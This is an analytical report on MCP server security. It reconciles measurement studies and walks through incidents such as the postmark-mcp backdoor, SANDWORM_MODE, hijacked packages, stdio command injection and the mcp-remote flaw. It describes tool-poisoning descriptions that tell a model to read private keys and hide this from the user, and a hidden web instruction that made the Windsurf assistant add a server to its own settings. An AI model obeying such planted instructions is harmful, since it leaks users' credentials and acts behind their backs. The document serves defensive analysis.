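| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers three days later. Padilla interprets this as a sign that developers deploy servers rapidly and without security review, but also mentions other causes, such as temporary website previews, automated test runs and laptops that lose their connection. The disappearances alone don't support the claim about security review, because a company could review a server thoroughly and still run it for only an afternoon.

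Some of the missing servers may have become safer. If an operator added a login between the two runs, the server would reject the opening message and drop out of the confirmed group. The scans may also have been inconsistent. Between 18 and 21 July, the number of confirmed servers more than tripled while the number of addresses rose by only 13%. That many new servers are unlikely to have appeared in three days, so inconsistent scanning may also explain some of the later fall.

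The turnover creates a problem for anyone who reports flaws, because a server may be gone before its operator reads the report, and the same code may then appear at a new address. A server's absence also does not prove that its flaws were fixed. Nine of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical on 21 July were absent on 24 July, and some of them may have moved.

### Reconciling 40.55%, 69.55% and 91.8%

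Padilla found that 380 of the 414 tested servers, or 91.8%, didn't use OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which combines the 40.55% of servers that require no credential with the 29.00% that use static tokens or keys.

| Measure | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| No credential at all | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of the 464 in the 21 July run |

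The way Padilla selected servers could account for the whole remaining gap, so the gap doesn't mean that security got worse between the two studies. Padilla tested only servers that answered the opening message without a credential, and many OAuth servers refuse it. As an invented example, suppose that 70 of 100 servers don't use OAuth. If 45 of those 70 answer the message, but only 4 of the 30 OAuth servers do, the tested group contains 49 servers. Of these, 45 don't use OAuth, which is 91.8%, compared with 70% of all servers.

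The order is reversed for servers that require no credential at all. On 21 July, Padilla counted 106 servers that let anyone call their tools, or 22.8% of that run. The paper's discussion section is wrong to call the 91.8% a "rate of unauthenticated servers", because that figure includes servers that require a static token or key. Padilla also states that all the tested servers were reachable without authentication. That is consistent with the count of 106 only if many servers answered the opening message without a credential but required one to call a tool.

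Neither percentage describes all MCP servers, because both studies leave out local servers that use stdio, servers on private networks and many that the search engines haven't indexed. Padilla cites the scanning company Censys, which counted about 21,000 reachable MCP endpoints in May 2026, many times the number in the July tests. Both studies also predate the 2026-07-28 revision, so they couldn't measure how many servers follow its rules.

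### Registry listings that somebody else could take over

Most users find servers through registries, so a weakness in a registry can affect them before they make any tool calls. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 entries from six registries in June and July 2025. Several registries may list the same project, so this count can include the same server more than once. Four of the registries store no code and only link to it, nearly always on GitHub.

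Li and Gao found two ways an attacker could take over such a link. In 212 cases, the developer had deleted the GitHub account, but the registry still listed the server. GitHub releases a deleted account's name after 90 days, so an attacker could register it and publish a hostile server at the old address. In another 304 cases, the developer had renamed the account. GitHub redirects visitors from the old name to the new one only until somebody else registers the old name and creates a project with the same title there.

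Together, these cases make up about 1% of the 52,539 entries in the four registries. The researchers checked that the account names were available but didn't register them, so the figure counts possible takeovers, not actual attacks. In 139 of the renamed cases, someone had also resubmitted the server under the new account name, leaving users to choose between a current listing and one that an attacker could take over.

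Other weaknesses came from developers' mistakes or loose naming habits. Among 5,659 example configurations on the registry mcp.so, Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had accidentally published. Five still worked, and a thief could have used them to change the code of the developers' servers. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, they found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in additions such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`. In 80.6% of the groups, different people maintained the packages. An impostor would therefore blend in easily, but these figures don't measure how many impostors there are, because two honest developers may well build servers for the same product.

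A listing may change after a user installs the server, even if the listing's owner stays the same. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) analysed all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of those with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertise between versions, and 40.6% had done so silently. In 4.2%, the remote server's address had moved to a different host under the same registry name. The protocol doesn't alert existing clients to such a move.

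Most of these changes are probably ordinary development. But they make a changed-definition attack harder to spot, because users who have to approve every harmless update may stop reading the requests. Many listings may also have no users. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) rated more than half of 8,401 projects from six marketplaces as low-value or abandoned, so the percentage of listings affected is a poor measure of the percentage of users at risk.

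### How many repositories contain exploitable code

Li and Gao also scanned the code behind the listings with Semgrep, a program that searches source code for risky patterns without running it. They found 833 vulnerable servers among about 31,000 whose tools they could extract, or 2.7%. They then read the code of a sample of 41 and confirmed 37. They counted a server as confirmed if a tool's argument reached a dangerous function without any check, whether or not a model would send a harmful value.

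Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, required a working attack. They scanned 39,884 repositories for three kinds of flaw: command injection, server-side request forgery and path traversal, in which a file name leads to files outside the intended folder. Their system works as follows:

1. It traces the arguments of each tool through the code and looks for paths to functions that run commands, open files or send web requests.
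2. It starts the server in a test environment, and a language model writes a request meant to make an AI agent call the tool with a harmful argument.
3. It records whether the agent chose the right tool and whether the harmful value reached the dangerous function.
4. It rewrites the request on the basis of that record and tries again.
5. It reports a vulnerability only if the attack has a visible effect, such as the contents of a file that the tool shouldn't read.

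The system found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which had CVE IDs when the paper appeared. Repeated attempts helped because agents often repaired suspicious arguments on their own, for example by removing the characters that would start a second command. One attack needed eight rounds. A real attacker could also make repeated attempts, since the code is public and anyone can practise on a private copy.

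Sun and colleagues report that their system raised no false alarms and missed 7.7% of the vulnerable servers in a test set of 130 vulnerable and 130 safe servers. The miss rate is probably too low, because the system itself had discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, its ten misses were among the other 63, a miss rate of 16%. Cisco's MCP Scanner, which reads only descriptions, still did much worse. It missed 73.1% of the vulnerable servers, since most of these flaws are in the code and don't show in a tool's description, and it wrongly flagged 24.6% of the safe ones.

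Figures are much higher when the standard of evidence is lower. In *My Credentials, Please* (2026), automatic code analysis flagged 2,818 of the 4,292 servers for which it produced results. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found serious problems in 11.14%, then lowered this to about 7.6% after checking 414 findings by hand and correcting for the errors found.

| Study | What counts | Rate |
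|---|---|---|
| *My Credentials, Please* | An automatic alert | 65.7% of 4,292 servers |
| Kraishan | A serious finding, corrected for measured errors | About 7.6% of 14,353 servers |
| Li and Gao | An unchecked path from a tool's argument to a dangerous function | 2.7% of about 31,000 servers |
| Sun and colleagues | A working attack through an AI agent | 106 vulnerabilities in 39,884 repositories, or about 0.3 per 100 |

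The studies also look for different flaws, so the standard of proof explains only part of the spread in their results. But a raw count of alerts is a poor guide to how many servers could be attacked. In *Hunt Them All*, a study of more than 19,000 repositories for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser judged that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities reported by an AI system were exploitable. The denominator matters too. *My Credentials, Please* reports its 2,818 flagged servers as 13.4% of the 21,097 listings it collected, although it had analysis results for only about a fifth of those listings.

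Estimates of tool poisoning vary just as much. Li and Gao searched descriptions for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and for tags that attract a model's attention. They found 18 suspicious servers, most of them demonstrations of the attack. According to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), Hasan and colleagues' *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025) examined 1,899 servers with automatic code analysis. Zhou and colleagues cite its tool poisoning rate as 5.5%. Padilla's software flagged 11.4% of the tested servers, but it also looked for tools whose definitions changed during the test.

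A suspicious description isn't necessarily hostile. One email server that Li and Gao examined used an "important" tag to tell the model to call a second tool, which removed the email from the inbox. The developer apparently wanted the two tools to work together. None of these studies establishes how many developers wrote such text to harm users.

### Which credentials servers use for other services

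The live-server studies measured how a client proves its identity to an MCP server. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examined how the MCP server gains access to upstream services. For the security vendor Astrix, Skverer collected 5,205 repositories and had a language model read each README, the introduction that developers write for users.

According to this survey, 88% of the servers need credentials. About 53% use static API keys or access tokens, 8.5% use OAuth, and the model couldn't classify the credentials of another 26.4%. Among servers with API keys, 79% receive them through environment variables.

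The 8.5% is not comparable to the 8.2% of Padilla's tested servers that used OAuth, because the two figures measure different uses of OAuth. Ana's tracker server could require OAuth from her assistant and still read the ticket database with a fixed key. It would then count as an OAuth server in a network scan but as a static-key server in Skverer's survey.

Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many upstream services don't support OAuth, so developers of MCP servers for those services have to ask users for an API key. MCP's specification also prescribes environment variables for passing credentials to stdio servers. The risk comes from keys that stay valid for years and from users often storing them in configuration files that any program running under the same account may be able to read.

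The large unclassified group is the biggest problem for the survey's figures, because if most of those servers used OAuth, the share of servers using OAuth would be several times higher. Skverer also analysed only what the README files state, which may differ from what the code does. Popular repositories are overrepresented in the sample, and about 30% of the downloaded projects were not real MCP servers. Astrix may also have a commercial interest in the results, since it sells a related product. It released the survey alongside a tool that fetches a server's keys from a secure vault when the server starts.

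### What code analysis and network tests miss

Code analysis can find a flaw in a rarely used tool that an outside tester might never trigger, and it can cover local servers that internet scans can't reach. Sun and colleagues traced arguments through code to find exactly which input would cause harm, whereas someone who only sends requests to a live server has to guess.

But the code doesn't show how an operator runs the server. The customer database was exposed because a server that should have been internal had no login. The same code on a private network would have been much less dangerous. A company may also put a sign-in gateway in front of code that has no login of its own. Sun and colleagues therefore leave authentication and deployment settings out of their study.

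This also helps explain why Kraishan found unauthenticated network exposure in 9.57% of the scanned servers, compared with Zhou and colleagues' 40.55%. Kraishan's total includes servers that run only on a user's machine and never accept network connections, while Zhou and colleagues counted only servers that were online.

Published server code may not run. *My Credentials, Please* reports an attempt to start 7,222 local servers, which succeeded for 86.3% of those written in Python, 72.7% of those written for Node (a system for running JavaScript) and only 11.9% of those written in Rust. A code scan counts a flaw in a server that nobody can start the same as a flaw in a popular product, though the first may matter little.

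Network tests avoid this problem because every server in them is running, but they are limited by what a tester may safely and legally do. Padilla left out attacks that could overload a server, and neither study used stolen tokens to read real accounts. A tester without an account also can't check most of what requires a login, such as whether the tracker server would let one customer read another's exports.

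Ana's mail server runs on her laptop, so only a code study could include it, and only if its developer publishes the code. The tracker's vendor keeps its code private, so only network tests could include the tracker. Zhou and colleagues' method could include it if it supports dynamic client registration (DCR), but Padilla's would exclude it from testing because it rejects requests without a token. Neither method covers a server that a company writes for its own staff and keeps on its internal network.

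## Incidents with malicious and hijacked server packages

An attacker who supplies a server's code doesn't need to find a flaw in it. Since September 2025, attackers have published an imitation of a real MCP server, added malware to genuine ones and installed a malicious server through unrelated packages. In each case, the hostile code arrived in a software package, the same way Ana's mail server reached her laptop.

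### How a server reaches a user's machine

Ana found her mail server in an online directory, which gave her a few lines to paste into her assistant's settings. For `@squawk/mcp`, a server that answers questions about aviation, the lines look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "squawk": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@squawk/mcp@0.11.0"]
    }
  }
}
```

`npx` downloads a package from npm and runs it, and `uvx` does the same for Python packages from PyPI. The `-y` option of `npx` skips the confirmation prompt before installation. The host runs this command every time it starts the server.

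The number at the end pins the server to one version. According to the server's README, reproduced on Socket's package page *@squawk/mcp*, `npx` usually reuses an earlier download if there is no number. Adding `@latest` makes it check npm for the newest version at every start, although it may still run an older stored copy.

Several people can therefore change what runs on Ana's laptop:

| Step | What happens | Who can change the code that runs |
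|---|---|---|
| Directory entry | Ana copies a package name and a command | Whoever writes the entry or runs the directory |
| Install command | The host reads the command from its settings file | Ana, or any program that can edit the file |
| Package registry | `npx` or `uvx` downloads the package | Anyone who can publish under that name, including a thief with the maintainer's credentials |
| Dependencies | The download brings in other packages that the server needs | The maintainers of all those packages |
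| Update | A later start may fetch a newer version | The same publishers, without any action by Ana |
| Remote server | The host connects to an address and installs nothing | The operator, at any time |

Ana would probably not recognise most dependencies by name. On 8 September 2025, an attacker used one maintainer's npm account to publish malicious versions of 18 popular packages, including `debug` and `chalk`. According to Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP*, the official TypeScript kit for MCP depends on them indirectly. Any server built with the kit could have fetched the malicious code, which was designed to steal from cryptocurrency wallets. The malicious versions did not stay on npm for long.

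Changes to a remote server such as the tracker are harder to detect. Outside researchers can compare two releases of a package line by line, but they can't download the tracker's code. If its operator began copying customers' data, researchers would have no new release to examine.

### What the official registry checks

The official MCP registry stores a description of each server and the name of its package. A separate service, such as npm or PyPI, hosts the code.

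Publishers must prove that they control the first part of a server's name. According to the registry's README on pkg.go.dev, to use a name that begins with `io.github.` and a username, a publisher must sign in to GitHub as that user or publish from one of that user's automated workflows. To use a name based on a web domain, the publisher must prove control of the domain.

For an npm package, the registry also checks that the `mcpName` field inside the package matches the server's name in the catalogue, so a publisher can't list somebody else's package as their own. But an imitator can copy a company's code, publish the copy on npm and list it under their own username. The imitator would pass both checks, because they control the username and the package.

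For a remote server, the registry verifies the name but does not check whether the publisher controls the server's address. Model Context Protocol leaves code scanning to the package registries and other directories that reuse the catalogue.

These checks also help only people who consult the catalogue. When Ana's host runs `npx`, it downloads the package directly from npm, and nothing compares the package with its registry entry.

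### The postmark-mcp backdoor

Companies use Postmark to send automatic email, such as receipts and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, had put the code of an official MCP server on GitHub. Postmark said in a statement that it had not published that server on npm before the attack, so anyone could take the name `postmark-mcp`.

A developer with the username "phanpak" uploaded a copy to npm under that name on 15 September 2025, according to The Hacker News. Two days later, version 1.0.16 added one line of code. When an assistant used this version to send an email, the process ran as follows:

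1. The model called the sending tool with a recipient and a text, and the host could show both to the user.
2. The server received the call and added a hidden recipient, a BCC address at the domain `giftshop.club`.
3. The server passed the message to Postmark, which sent it to both recipients.
4. The server reported success, and the model saw nothing unusual.

The attack changed the server itself, so a host that compared tool descriptions or checked recipients would have found nothing wrong. The attack didn't need prompt injection or a change to the tool's description.

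The attacker gained the authority to send mail through the customer's Postmark account. The server's process could also do whatever the user's account allowed, but the reports describe no use of that access. The attacker is known to have stolen only emails sent through the server. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) lists four tools in the genuine server. Two send email, one lists templates and one reports delivery statistics, so the copied code gave the attacker no tool for reading a company's inbox.

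The security company Koi found the backdoor when its software flagged a change in behaviour in version 1.0.16. The developer did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm. Koi published its report on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, so the malicious code was public for at most about eight days before the warning. Copies already installed kept working and forwarding mail.

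Many accounts of the incident mix recorded figures with Koi's estimates:

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1,643 downloads in total | A download count reported by The Hacker News |
| About 1,500 downloads a week | A download count reported by Koi |
| About 300 affected organisations | Koi's assumption that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use |
| 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day | Koi's further assumption that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day |

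Koi calls the last two figures a "guestimate". They depend heavily on the 20%, for which it gives no evidence. If only 2% of the downloads were in use, the same calculation would give 30 organisations and 300 to 1,500 emails a day. Some of the 1,643 downloads were of the clean versions, and repeated downloads and automated scanners may also inflate the count. Neither Koi nor Postmark named an organisation whose emails had been stolen.

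The dates also contradict part of Koi's account. Koi describes a tool that users could have trusted for months before it became malicious, and both Koi and Postmark say the attacker built trust over 15 versions. If the upload date is right, all 15 appeared within about two days. The package probably owed its credibility more to Postmark's name and the developer's genuine-looking GitHub profile than to a long track record.

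Koi argues that the case shows MCP is fundamentally broken, because an assistant uses such a tool hundreds of times without anyone checking it. Semgrep replies that the attacker used methods familiar from other package attacks, and that installing the genuine server from GitHub would have prevented the theft. Semgrep is right about the method, since a malicious email library could have copied messages the same way. But Koi's point about scale has some merit, because an assistant may send many messages that no one checks afterwards.

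### SANDWORM_MODE and the planted server

In February 2026, attackers used ordinary npm packages to add a malicious MCP server to coding assistants. Kodem's *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026) dates the first public report, by the security company Socket, to 20 February. The attackers had published 19 packages with names close to those of popular ones, such as `suport-color` instead of `supports-color`.

Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, and CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) describe the attack in detail:

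1. A developer installs the misspelt package. When a program loads it, hidden code runs with the developer's rights.
2. The code collects npm and GitHub tokens, passwords in environment variables and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. It sends the wallet keys to the attackers immediately.
3. On a developer's computer, it then waits 48 to 96 hours. On an automated build machine, it continues without a delay.
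4. It uses the stolen tokens to add itself to the developer's own packages and repositories, and sends out the other secrets it has collected.
5. It writes an MCP server into a hidden folder and registers it in the settings files of assistants such as Cursor, Windsurf and Claude Desktop.
6. The assistant loads the server's tool descriptions. They tell the model to read private keys and cloud credentials, pass them to the server as an argument and not mention this to the user.

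The last step is tool poisoning. The attackers' code already had the developer's rights, so it could connect the server by editing the settings file, and the attackers didn't have to persuade anyone to do it.

The planted server may have stolen very little. Raj, who analysed the code for the security company Endor Labs, found that the server only saved the credentials to a file on the same computer and had no way to send them. He found no other part of the malware that collected the file. CrowdStrike describes the server's instructions as a way to steal credentials but doesn't explain how they would leave the computer. Raj's finding suggests that the feature was unfinished. Other parts of the malware did the actual stealing. The server could still be a risk later, because removing the misspelt package leaves the server's entry in the assistant's settings.

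Endor Labs' scanner flagged the packages two to five minutes after publication, mainly because they contained large amounts of disguised code. Such an alert doesn't protect people who don't use the scanner. By the time Raj's analysis appeared in late February, npm no longer offered any of the known packages.

Detection on an infected computer was harder. CrowdStrike investigated 14 behaviours of the malware and found a usable signal for nine. Only two of those signals were clear enough to justify alerts to customers. Much of the malware's activity looked normal, because coding assistants also edit settings files and run commands, and release systems also publish packages. The delay made detection harder still, because a company might have deleted its record of the installation by the time the later steps began.

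### Hijacked releases of genuine servers

A hijacked package keeps its real name and publisher, so a user who checks both will find nothing wrong. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, lists three malicious versions of `@postman/postman-mcp-server`, the server of Postman, a company that makes software for testing APIs. The record, dated 25 November 2025, refers to Shai-Hulud 2.0, a campaign that spread through npm using stolen credentials.

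A related campaign, Mini Shai-Hulud, reached `@squawk/mcp` in May 2026. It spread widely from TanStack, which makes popular web application libraries. As Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45321* explains, attackers ran their own code in TanStack's automated build system and took a publishing token from its memory. On 11 May, they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes.

The malware then looked for publishing credentials wherever it ran and used them to infect other packages. By the end of the day, Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages. The list in Silva's *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* includes 22 packages from the `@squawk` project and two other packages with MCP in their names, `cmux-agent-mcp` and `nextmove-mcp`.

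OSV's *MAL-2026-3448* (2026) lists versions 0.9.1 to 0.9.5 of `@squawk/mcp` as malicious. Snyk's *@squawk/mcp* dates the last clean version before the attack, 0.9.0, to 7 May and the next clean one, 0.9.6, to 14 June.

The genuine server needs little authority. Most of its tools use aviation data stored in the package, and only the live weather tools contact another site when a model calls them. But the malware had all the rights of the account that ran it. Silva lists GitHub and npm tokens, cloud credentials, environment variables and secrets in local files among its targets. A review of the server's tools would have missed this risk, because the malware didn't use them.

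OSV published its record at 00:21 UTC on 12 May, about five hours after the first malicious TanStack releases. The record doesn't include the time npm removed the five versions. The number of victims is unknown, but it may be small because this server has about 92 downloads a week, according to Socket's page.

### Packages that took the names of known servers

Some official MCP servers have npm names that begin with their publisher's scope, such as `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github`. Only someone with publishing rights for that scope can add packages to it. People and coding assistants often leave out the scope and run a command such as `npx mcp-server-github`. If no program of that name is installed, `npx` looks for an npm package with the same name, which anyone could have registered.

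Lupin & Holmes' *npx Used Confusion and It's Super Effective* (2026) calls this technique npx confusion. It requires only a name that seems natural and has no owner, not a typing mistake. The security company Aikido registered 14 such names in July 2025 to see whether anyone would use them. One, `styleguidist`, had 805 downloads, which Aikido interprets as hundreds of real attempts to run it.

In June 2026, packages appeared under the short names of several well-known MCP servers. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026) describes `mcp-server-github`, which ran a script as soon as npm installed it. The script sent the computer's name, the current folder and details of the operating system and npm software to an address controlled by the package's author. OSV has similar records for `mcp-server-git` and for servers named after Supabase, Postgres and other products, and their scripts used the same address.

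In the README for `mcp-server-git`, which Pkg Stats' *mcp-server-git* reproduces, the author describes the packages as part of an authorised security research project and says they collect no tokens, keys or file contents. OSV's description of the script is consistent with the claim about data collection, but the README doesn't identify who authorised the project. People who installed the package by mistake had no chance to refuse before it sent their data, and a folder name can reveal a client or an unreleased product.

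The incident is strong evidence that the names were available but weak evidence of criminal activity. A thief could have registered the same names and put SANDWORM_MODE's code in the installation script. But counting this experiment as several attacks would make a total of malicious MCP packages misleading. OpenSourceMalware attributes between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV between October 2024 and January 2025 to bug bounty researchers.

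Amazon's package scanner reported the first version of `mcp-server-github` on 9 June and a second on 12 June. OSV doesn't record whether or when npm removed them.

More cases followed in the summer. On 7 July, Xygeni (2026) confirmed over 20 malicious versions in a cluster named `mcp-server-pg`. OSV's *MAL-2026-10481* (2026) covers `polymarket-mcp-v2` and refers to a report on the theft of wallet keys. In September, OSV's *MAL-2026-16062* (2026) described `@yongot/canary-mcp-test`, whose name suggests another experiment. The package sent out the computer's name and details of the user account.

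### Which precautions would have worked

Four common precautions are pinning a version, checking a provenance record, relying on the MCP registry's name checks and isolating the server. None would have stopped all of the main attacks:

| Precaution | postmark-mcp | SANDWORM_MODE | @squawk/mcp | June packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Yes, at 1.0.15 or earlier | Only against infected updates of genuine packages | Yes, at 0.9.0, unless a dependency was infected | No |
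| Provenance record | Only if the user required a build by Postmark | Only if the user required the genuine project | Probably not | Only if the user required the official project |
| Registry name check | Only if the user required a name that Postmark controlled | No | No | Only if the user started from the official entry |
| Isolation | No | Mostly, if it covered the installation | Mostly, if it covered the installation | Partly |

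If Ana had pinned `@squawk/mcp` at version 0.9.0 before 11 May, her assistant would have started that version during the attack and ignored the five malicious releases. Pinning `mcp-server-github` at 0.0.1 would not have protected her, because that first version already contained the reporting script, and her assistant would have kept running it even if a clean release had followed.

Pinning a package does not protect a developer if the pinned version is already malicious, even if earlier versions were safe. A developer who installed `postmark-mcp` on 20 September 2025 and pinned the newest version would have kept the backdoor. Pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody has to review new versions and update the pin.

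Pinning the server's version doesn't necessarily fix the versions of its dependencies. `@squawk/mcp` uses other `@squawk` packages, which the attackers also infected. If version 0.9.0 accepted small updates to them, installing it during the attack could have fetched malicious code despite the pin. To prevent this, Ana's firm would have to install the server with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package.

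Waiting before accepting a new release gives scanners time to examine it. A seven-day wait would have kept out the malicious `@squawk/mcp` versions, which OSV listed within hours, but would have let in version 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` on 24 September, one day before Koi's report.

A provenance record is a signed statement of which code repository and build process produced a package, which pinning does not establish. For an imitation like `postmark-mcp`, a record could have shown that the package did not come from Postmark's repository, but this could have protected only users who knew which repository to expect and refused anything else.

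Even a user who checked a package's provenance would have had no warning if attackers had hijacked its build system. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that the malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance records because the attackers published them through TanStack's real build process. It is unclear whether the malicious `@squawk/mcp` versions had such records. Signed tool definitions and server attestation have the same limit, since an attacker who controls the publisher's systems may be able to produce valid signatures.

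The MCP registry's name checks have a similar gap. They could have helped a user tell Postmark's server from an imitation, if Postmark had listed its server and the user had started from that entry. The hijacked Postman and `@squawk` releases came through the genuine packages, so name checks could not have exposed them. SANDWORM_MODE bypassed the registry by writing its server into the settings files.

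Isolation works best when a server needs little access. A container, which gives a program its own restricted set of files and network connections, could run `@squawk/mcp` with no access to Ana's files and a connection only to the weather site. The malware would then have found almost nothing to steal and had no way to send it. The download would also have to happen inside a container, because malware of this kind can run during installation. In the June cases, a container would have hidden the laptop's real name and folders, and a network limit during installation could have blocked the report.

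Isolating the `postmark-mcp` server would not have stopped it from stealing email, because it sent the stolen copies over the same connection to Postmark as the legitimate messages. Only a check outside the server could have stopped them, such as a rule at the mail provider that rejects unapproved recipients, including those in the BCC field.

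## Incidents caused by flaws in legitimate servers and clients

An honest developer's mistake can expose users as badly as malicious code. No account of the cases below reports an attack in the wild. One case was an accidental exposure of customers' data, and the others were flaws that researchers found. The cases differ mainly in what failed: control over the command that starts a local server, the client's check of a sign-in address, the server's check of where it sends requests, or the limits on the data and text the server returns.

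### Commands that start local servers

To start a local server, a host runs a command from its settings, such as the `npx` line for `@squawk/mcp`. The official development kits run this command on the host's behalf. In Python, the code might look like this:

```python
server = StdioServerParameters(
    command="python",
    args=["ticket_server.py"]
)
```

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published in April 2026, calls this a critical flaw in MCP's design. The kits run any command they receive. If a command starts a program that isn't an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but only after the program has run. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* adds that developers get no warning when they fill these fields with text from a user.

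Anthropic rejected the report. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a personal blog post, Anthropic replied that running the command is an explicit part of how stdio works and "does represent a secure default". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes a second reply, that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio, but did not change the design.

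Whether this behaviour is dangerous depends on who can set the command. When Ana adds a server to her assistant's settings, she chooses a program to run on her own laptop, which is what the feature is for. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* covers products in which other people could make that choice:

| Deployment | Who can set the command | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The developer writes a fixed command into the code | The developer | The intended use |
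| A desktop assistant reads a settings file | The user, and an attacker whose text gets the assistant to edit the file | Windsurf, Cursor |
| A web application has a settings page without effective login | Anyone who can reach the page | LangFlow, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat |
| A web application lets account holders add local servers | Anyone with a suitable account | LiteLLM, LangBot, Bisheng |
| A web application offers only remote servers but also accepts stdio settings | Anyone who may add a remote server and alters the request | Letta, DocsGPT |

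LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, gave a session token to anyone who requested one. An outsider could use it to add a "server" that ran any command they chose. OX Security found more than 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet. Bisheng required an account, but anyone could register for one.

Running such an application only on one's own computer may not be enough to secure it. OX Security describes an attack on GPT Researcher, a research assistant, in which a hostile web page could trigger a command on the user's machine when the user opens the page. The attacker would not need a direct connection to the application.

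Letta's web page offered only remote servers, but the software behind it also accepted stdio servers. The researchers captured a request to test a connection, changed the server type to stdio and added a command, which ran on Letta's production machines. Letta and DocsGPT have since fixed their hosted services.

### Why a list of allowed programs failed

Flowise and Upsonic had tried to restrict the command to a few programs, including `npx`. OX Security got past Flowise's filter with an `npx` option that runs another command. Blocking that option would not stop an attacker from publishing a harmful package and having `npx` run it.

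This weakens one of OX Security's proposed remedies, a list of allowed commands in the official kits. Such a list has to cover the arguments as well as the program. OX Security also suggested that developers write out complete commands and let users choose among them. That would stop these attacks but would not suit a desktop assistant whose users want to install servers unknown to the developer. A third suggestion was a setting that developers must turn on before the kit will run arbitrary commands. This would make a dangerous choice visible in the code but would not block an attack.

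### Whether Anthropic's reply covers these cases

Anthropic's point about permission applies to an assistant on the user's own computer, but not to LangFlow, where a stranger filled in the settings and the owner had no chance to refuse.

Even a desktop client can run an attacker's command without the user's approval. In the Windsurf attack (CVE-2026-30615), the user copied a harmless-looking prompt from the attacker's website. When Windsurf fetched the site, it received a different page with a hidden instruction. It then added a server to its own settings file, and the server's command ran without approval. OX Security calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the user first had to copy the prompt. Its announcement also lists Cursor as "zero-click", but according to the advisory, Cursor and the other coding assistants tested asked for at least one approval. Users could approve the edit without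 knowing what it contained.

Other developers took Anthropic's side. LangChain replied that application authors must check untrusted input, and the makers of FastMCP, another MCP library, that stdio starts a program by design. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy likewise does not treat attacks between a client and its local server as vulnerabilities. Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, compares stdio to ordinary development tools and lists six kinds of project file that may run commands when a developer opens a folder in an editor. The comparison is reasonable for a developer's laptop but much less relevant to a public web form, because nobody expects a form to give visitors control of the machine behind it.

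The missing check therefore belonged in the web applications, which should not have let outsiders define local servers. The development kit can't distinguish a developer's command from a stranger's. Still, OX Security fairly points out that the kit made the mistake easy, and a required setting or a clear warning would take little effort to add.

Some vendors also replied that the command runs in a sandbox. OX Security agrees that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but notes that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

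Version 1.83.7 of LiteLLM, which routes requests to language models, fixed the flaw. Upsonic added only a warning, and the advisory lists no fix for several other products, including LangFlow.

The headline figures, 150 million downloads of software in the supply chain and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, are estimates of exposure. Neither counts the systems on which an outsider could set the command. The count of more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers is more concrete, but a reachable server isn't necessarily exploitable. The strongest evidence is that OX Security ran commands on six live services.

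### A hostile server's attack on mcp-remote

A remote server normally has no access to Ana's disk, but a flaw in the client can give it access. `mcp-remote` is a small program that lets hosts that support only local servers connect to remote ones. The host starts it as a local server, and it forwards messages over the internet. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes how a hostile server could use the sign-in process to run commands on the user's machine:

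1. The user adds the server's address to the host's settings, and the host starts `mcp-remote`.
2. The server refuses the first request and demands authorization.
3. `mcp-remote` fetches the authorization metadata, which should contain the address of a sign-in page.
4. The hostile server supplies a specially written value in place of that address.
5. `mcp-remote` passes the value to a library that opens addresses in the browser. On Windows, the library does this through PowerShell, a program that runs system commands, and PowerShell runs the command hidden in the value.

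The user never reaches a consent page. The issuer comparison would not help either, because the attacker controls both values.

Neither the official TypeScript kit nor `mcp-remote` checked that the value was an ordinary web address. The kit parsed it as a URL, but a URL can also point to a program on the same computer or begin with an invented prefix. `mcp-remote` then opened whatever the kit returned.

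The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. On Windows, JFrog's researchers gained full control over the command. On macOS and Linux, they could start programs but had little control over their arguments. An attacker could exploit the flaw by running their own server, taking over a legitimate one, or altering unencrypted traffic on the same local network.

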